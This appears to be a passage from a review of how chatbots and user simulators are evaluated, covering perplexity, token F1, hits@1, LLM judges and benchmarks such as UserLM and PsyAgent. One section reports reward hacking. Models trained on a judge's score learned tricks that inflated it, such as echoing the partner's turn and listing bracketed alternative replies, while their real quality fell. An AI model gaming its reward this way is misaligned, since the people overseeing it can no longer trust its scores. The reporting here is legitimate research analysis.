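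Developers often need only to rank systems, and averaging over many conversations makes that easier. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding assistants in conversation, an automatic judge agreed moderately with people about the coherence of individual dialogues (a kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). It still correctly ordered 84.3% of the system pairs that people had clearly separated. But averaging reduces only random errors. All the automatic judges in the 2025 competition gave Mistral's chatbot relatively high scores, while the students ranked it significantly lower, and more conversations would not have corrected that.

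In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o did not appear to favour its own writing when it acted as a judge. The gap between its ratings and those of three trained annotators was about the same for its own conversations as for other models'. This is reassuring, but it covers only one judge and one kind of material. The check is easy to repeat whenever a model rates its own conversations.

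### What happens when a model trains on a judge's score

A judge that works well for measurement can fail as a training target, because the model learns whatever raises the score. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by training copies of their 3-billion-parameter model on ratings from a judge of the same size. The judge compared each reply with the recorded one and scored how similar the meaning was and how much of the recorded reply's information it included. They had dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because even Claude Opus 4.5's scores on them had correlations of only about 0.35 with people's.

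| Training | Average log-probability of recorded replies | Win rate against recorded replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| On recorded replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| On the judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| On the judge's score, with reasoning before each reply | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, and the version that reasoned first ended with the highest, about 1.8 out of 2, but its replies had become long and effusive. The models learned to repeat the partner's last turn, add needless questions, and put several alternative replies in brackets so that one might match. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models then learned others. In this experiment, perplexity got much worse while the judge's score improved, and the annotators' judgements agreed with perplexity.

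The judge was a small model, and the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Cost and rate limits kept the researchers from using Opus as the judge in training, so they could not find out which tricks a model would learn against a stronger judge.

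## Applying the three scores to assistants and simulated users

Perplexity, token F1 and hits@1 all compare a model with what a person said next, so a poor score is a fault only if the model is supposed to talk like that person. Companies train most current chatbots to be assistants instead, and a helpful answer often looks nothing like the next line of a casual chat.

### Assistants and the recorded reply

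An assistant starts as a base model, trained to predict text from a huge collection written mostly by people. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, producing an instruction-tuned model. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that this second stage is meant to produce predictable responses in one consistent voice.

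Suppose someone writes "my car won't start", and the recorded reply is "ugh , that happened to me last week ." An assistant would probably suggest checking the battery. If its answer has 60 words and three of them match the recorded reply, its token F1 is 6/67, or 0.09. Even if the answer contained all seven recorded words, its F1 would be only 0.21. The assistant's perplexity on the recorded reply will probably be high, because a model that has learned not to claim to own a car gives such a reply a low probability.

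Hits@1 is less affected in principle, since a model can pick out the reply a person would give even if it would rarely generate that reply itself. But if researchers rank the candidates by the model's own probabilities, its bias towards assistant-like wording also affects the ranking. A poor score may therefore mean that an assistant can't follow a casual conversation, or only that its developers trained it for a different job.

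### UserLM, a model of the user's side

A user simulator plays the human side of a conversation, so the recorded reply is its natural target. The case for perplexity rests on two criteria, human-like output and human variety, which came from Schatzmann and colleagues' work on user simulators.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained user simulators on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They removed near-duplicates (one prompt template appeared in 81,196 conversations), which left 384,336 conversations. They split the data by user, so no test user also appeared in training. The simulators, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, are Llama base models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained to predict the user's turns instead of ChatGPT's. They also learned to produce a special token when the user would end the conversation.

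Each conversation came with an intent, a short summary of what the user wanted, such as recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The main test used PRISM, a separate set of 8,011 conversations between people and language models. USP-8b, in the table, is an earlier simulator that other researchers trained on different chat logs.

| Model | Perplexity on PRISM, no intent | Perplexity on PRISM, with intent |
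|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Base | 89.98 | 40.86 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 35.02 | 20.80 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 40.25 | 36.29 |
| USP-8b | 50.91 | 30.16 |
| UserLM-1b | 18.58 | 10.33 |
| UserLM-8b | 14.92 | 7.42 |

UserLM-8b and Llama3-8b-Instruct come from the same base model and split text in the same way, so their perplexities are comparable. UserLM-8b's perplexity was 7.42 and Llama3-8b-Instruct's was 36.29, so UserLM-8b gave the user's tokens about 4.9 times as much probability on average (a geometric mean). Its lead was largest on the first turn.

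GPT-4o wrote the intent summaries after reading the whole conversation, including the turns being scored. It was instructed to leave out specific details, but the summaries still reveal something about what the user will say. The comparison is fair because every model received the same summaries, and UserLM-8b also leads clearly without them. Still, its perplexity of 7.42 is lower than a simulator could be expected to achieve if it were given only what the user wanted at the start.

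The larger instruction-tuned Llama did worse than the smaller one, with a perplexity of 36.29 against 20.80. The larger model also did worse when UserLM's training started from these assistants instead of from base models, at 27.25 against 18.45. Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators. The comparison covers only two sizes, from slightly different generations of Llama, so it suggests this pattern but doesn't establish a general rule.

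### Testing what the simulator writes

The team also had the simulators write their own turns and checked properties that perplexity doesn't measure directly. These tests could include GPT-4o, for which the paper gives no perplexity.

| Test | UserLM-8b | USP-8b | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first turns | 94.6 | 94.4 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| Word overlap with the intent (lower is better) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
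| Ending the conversation when the user did (F1) | 63.5 | 21.3 | 1.4 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 80.2 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 90.2 |
| Keeping to the user's role | 94.0 | 98.1 | 38.9 | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 94.7 | 97.6 | 71.0 | – |

The F1 for endings measures how well predicted endings match real ones, whereas token F1 measures shared words. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation, although its prompt included instructions for doing so.

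In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulated user fails if it starts answering its own question, which GPT-4o did about 60% of the time. In the last test, the assistant proposes a different topic, and the simulated user should insist on its original question. Neither test has human figures. Real users sometimes accept a new topic, so a perfect score on the last test might not be realistic.

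USP-8b did slightly better than UserLM-8b on both of these tests, despite a perplexity four times as high. A perplexity test would not show this, because it uses recorded turns from real users, who rarely forget which side of the conversation they are on.

### A harder user for GPT-4o

Naous and colleagues then let the simulators talk to an assistant, GPT-4o, about 65 tasks, each a maths word problem or a short Python program. The simulator received the full problem and could reveal it over several turns. Each simulator had ten conversations per task, and a conversation counted as a success if any of the assistant's solutions was correct.

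| Simulated user | All tasks | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 85% | 70% |
| UserLM-8b | 57.4% | 46% | 63% |

The paper attributes the fall from 74.6% to 57.4% to UserLM-8b's more realistic behaviour. UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace more than GPT-4o did, and in 44% of conversations it added demands that weren't in the task, such as a name for the function.

Most of the fall was in maths, where missing information is another likely explanation. UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5% of the facts in the maths problems, against 97.1% for the GPT-4o simulator, and the assistant needed every fact to solve them. In programming, the two simulators revealed similar shares of the facts (76.6% and 79.1%), and success fell by only seven points.

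The researchers also had to restrict UserLM-8b for this experiment because its unfiltered turns weren't good enough. They limited its turns to 25 words, stopped it from ending conversations, blocked some opening words and discarded exact repetitions. A model with excellent perplexity still needed these restrictions to hold a usable conversation. No real users attempted the same tasks, so we don't know whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the success rate GPT-4o would have with people. The experiment does show that the choice of simulator can change an assistant's measured success by 17 points, which a perplexity score alone couldn't predict.

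### Perplexity on human text and on the model's own text

A model that imitates people perfectly should have about the same perplexity on its own replies as on theirs, because both come from the same distribution. Kang and colleagues used this as a test, computing each model's perplexity on the recorded human turn and on a turn it had written for the same context. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five sets of conversations, two of which are in the table.

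| Model | Reddit, human text | Reddit, own text | WildChat, human text | WildChat, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 23.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 32.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

On Reddit, the instruction-tuned models assigned very low perplexity to their own writing and high perplexity to human writing. They had narrowed their output to a small range of replies that people seldom give. The base models' perplexities for the two were closer, but higher for their own replies than for people's, so they had probably spread some probability over things people don't say.

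The pattern doesn't hold on WildChat, where the instruction-tuned Llama also predicted its own text less well than human text, by almost the same ratio as the base version. The comparison therefore doesn't distinguish the two versions there, although the base version still predicts the human turns better.

A model can have the same perplexity on human text as on its own text and still imitate people badly. If 90% of people answer a question "yes" and 10% "no", a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 on both the human answers and its own, yet it says "no" five times as often as people do. The error is visible in the perplexity on human answers, because a perfect model would score 1.38. Perplexity on the model's own text is therefore useful for diagnosing why a model does badly, but it can't replace perplexity on human text.

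The base Llama's perplexity of 4.33 on human WildChat text equals UserLM-8b's score on WildChat with the intent, though the base model had no special training on user turns. The two figures aren't comparable, because Kang and colleagues left out opening turns and used different prompts. But a similar base model scored 48.13 in *Flipping the Dialogue*, so the prompt and the choice of turns can evidently change perplexity many times over. Part of UserLM's lead over base models not trained on user turns may therefore come from how the researchers prompted those models.

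One example shows how instruction-tuned models differ from people. In a trip-planning conversation, the user has a private list of preferences, and the partner opens with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The person replied, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model replied similarly. The instruction-tuned model immediately asked for recommendations and mentioned two preferences from the list, COVID safety and outdoor seating. Across model families, instruction-tuned simulators averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per turn, while people averaged 0.9.

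Kang and colleagues also tried having an instruction-tuned model choose among replies written by a base model, without editing them. In booking conversations, this system came closer to the order in which people make requests and give information than either kind of model did alone. They report no perplexity for it. Computing one would require the probability that the two models together produce a particular reply, which depends on the selection as well as on the base model.

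### Simulators that judge the assistant

A realistic user simulator should complain about an answer when a real user would. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, measured this alongside perplexity. They trained Google's Gemma 3 base models on WildChat in two ways. One version learned only to write the user's next turn, while the other first wrote a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last answer, including a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a reaction.

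The test covered 9,484 user turns, and the real user criticised the assistant in 3,464 of them. Critique F1 measures how well a simulator's complaints coincide with the real ones.

| Simulator | Perplexity | Critique F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt only | – | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, with a prompt only | 15.26 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained on user turns | 3.30 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained with hidden evaluations | 3.11 | 69.9 |
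| Gemma 3 12B, trained with hidden evaluations | 3.13 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained with hidden ratings only | 3.63 | 76.4 |

The 27B model with hidden evaluations had a better (lower) perplexity than the other trained 27B version but a worse critique F1, and it missed more of the occasions when real users complained. The 12B version that wrote only a rating had a worse perplexity than the full version but a better critique F1. In both cases, anyone choosing a simulator by perplexity alone would pick the one that complains less reliably.

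The perplexities of the versions with hidden evaluations are, if anything, slightly too high. The researchers sampled one evaluation for each turn and computed the probability of the recorded turn given that evaluation. The model's overall probability for the turn is an average over all the evaluations it might have written. Using that overall probability would give an equal or lower loss on average, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms.

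Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in the critique scores may come partly from being scored by its own judgments of what counts as a complaint, because it also labelled the real users' reactions and classified the simulators' reactions. The team also compared the simulators' ratings with those of people in 909 other conversations. The trained 12B model's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, compared with 0.30 for the same-sized model that was only prompted.

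### Ten guesses at the next turn

Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) allow for the one-to-many problem in *Sim4IA-Bench* by asking the user simulator for ten guesses instead of one. Their benchmark contains 160 sessions from CORE, a search engine for academic papers. Half are sequences of search queries, and half are conversations with an assistant. In the test sessions, they withhold the user's last query or utterance, and the simulator has to predict it.

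They score the guesses in several ways:

- **Semantic similarity** compares the meaning of each guess with the real query and averages over the ten.
- **Search-result overlap** is the share of the top ten search results that a guess and the real query have in common.
- **The Rank-Diversity Score** rewards good guesses near the top of the list and penalises repetition.

To calculate the last of these, the program adds 1/rank for every guess with a similarity of at least 0.7, then multiplies the total by 1 minus the average word overlap between guesses. Ten near-copies of one good guess would total 2.93, but an overlap of 0.9 would reduce the final score to 0.29. Two good guesses at ranks 1 and 4, in a list with an overlap of 0.2, would score 1.00.

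In the search-query task, only the measure that penalises repetition showed that a rule-based program lacked variety. The program stayed close to the user's earlier queries and scored high on similarity, with the best search-result overlap, much as a constant string did well on token F1 in ConvAI2. The other two measures average over all ten guesses, so they favour ten cautious guesses over ten different ones that include the right answer. Scoring only the best guess would fix that, but it would also reward guessing widely.

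The conversational half is less realistic. Gemma 3 wrote the assistant's turns after seeing the user's upcoming utterances, so the context may contain hints about what the user says next. Kruff and colleagues also found that the simulated utterances still read like search queries. The benchmark doesn't use perplexity, which couldn't be computed anyway for the guesses that participants wrote by hand.

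### PsyAgent's ConvAI2 scores

Some researchers still apply all three 2018 scores to current assistants. Meng and Chen (2026) introduced PsyAgent, a method that gives a language model a detailed character, with a personality profile, a life history and guidance for different social situations. As an outside check, they ran four instruction-tuned models on the ConvAI2 validation set, first with the original persona and then with a PsyAgent description replacing it.

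| System | Perplexity | Hits@1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original persona | 27.10 | 28.4% | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PsyAgent description | 26.80 | 29.2% | 16.3 |
| Hugging Face's 2018 entry, hidden test set | 16.28 | 80.7% | 19.5 |

The Llama model is worse on every score than the winner of the 2018 automatic round, a much older and smaller model. The 2018 model was trained on PersonaChat, while *PsyAgent* mentions no such training in its account of the ConvAI2 test and describes only a change of persona text, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots have become worse at conversation.

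Several differences could affect perplexity. The hidden test set was easier, so the 2018 model would probably have scored between 17.5 and 19.2 on the validation set. The models also use different tokenizers. If Llama's produced 10% to 13% fewer tokens, that would close the remaining gap, but a difference that large is unlikely because PersonaChat consists mostly of short, common words. The paper also describes all its metrics as averages over examples. If that means averaging a separate perplexity for each reply instead of computing one pooled figure, it may also have raised the score.

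Instruction tuning may matter more than any of these. On Reddit, it raised the same Llama model's perplexity on human text by a factor of 1.75, which is more than the factor of 1.66 between 16.28 and 27.10. The lack of PersonaChat training can't be the whole explanation, because OPT, a base model, scored 10.8 without it, though OPT is far larger. Running the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on the same items would be a simple way to measure the effect of instruction tuning.

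The gap in hits@1 has a clearer cause. Meng and Chen ranked candidates by the model's log-likelihood, without a trained ranking head like the 2018 winner's. If the lists had the usual 20 candidates, 28.4% is good for ranking by likelihood, since no other generative entrant in ConvAI2 got above 17.1%. The nine-word string of common words had an F1 of 20.5 on the validation set, higher than all eight F1 results in *PsyAgent*.

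The comparison within the paper is sounder because the items and the network stay the same. PsyAgent improved all three scores for all four models, but only slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B, hits@1 rose by 0.8 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points if the test used all 7,801 items. It is also unclear whether the description's content or its extra length helped. For their personality test, the researchers tried a description of similar length with another character's background. The same control on ConvAI2 would help answer this question.

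### Style and conversational ability

These results suggest that much of a next-reply score measures how closely a model matches a dataset's style. PersonaChat replies are short, informal and full of stock phrases about pets and hobbies. A model can learn this style from the training set without getting better at listening or at keeping a conversation interesting. An assistant that does both well may score lower because it writes longer sentences than the crowdworkers did.

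*PsyAgent* also reports a large improvement in human ratings alongside small improvements in perplexity and F1. Raters compared 90 pairs of conversations with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without PsyAgent. Ratings of how consistently the model stayed in character rose from 4.07 to 4.91 out of 7 with PsyAgent. On ConvAI2, PsyAgent lowered the same-sized model's perplexity from 31.60 to 30.90 and raised its F1 from 15.0 to 15.6. The comparison is loose because the rated conversations followed fixed scripts about work, friendship and setbacks, and the PsyAgent version in the human study apparently had extra training.

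A user simulator needs to match users' style, but this may contribute less to its usefulness than perplexity suggests. Naous and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant in conversations with different simulators, then measured the share of requirements its answers met on real users' tasks. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training. It met 40.5% after training with a simulator that had only a prompt and a perplexity of 17.48, and 41.4% after training with one that had hidden evaluations and a perplexity of 3.65. Both simulators supplied their own ratings as the reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising with any simulated user, and the nearly fivefold difference in perplexity corresponded to less than one extra percentage point.

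A researcher could separate style from ability by adding a few PersonaChat replies by other speakers to an assistant's prompt. These would give the model examples of how people in the dataset write without revealing anything about the test conversation. If the assistant's perplexity and F1 improved sharply but people rated its conversations no higher, most of its original deficit on those two scores was due to style.
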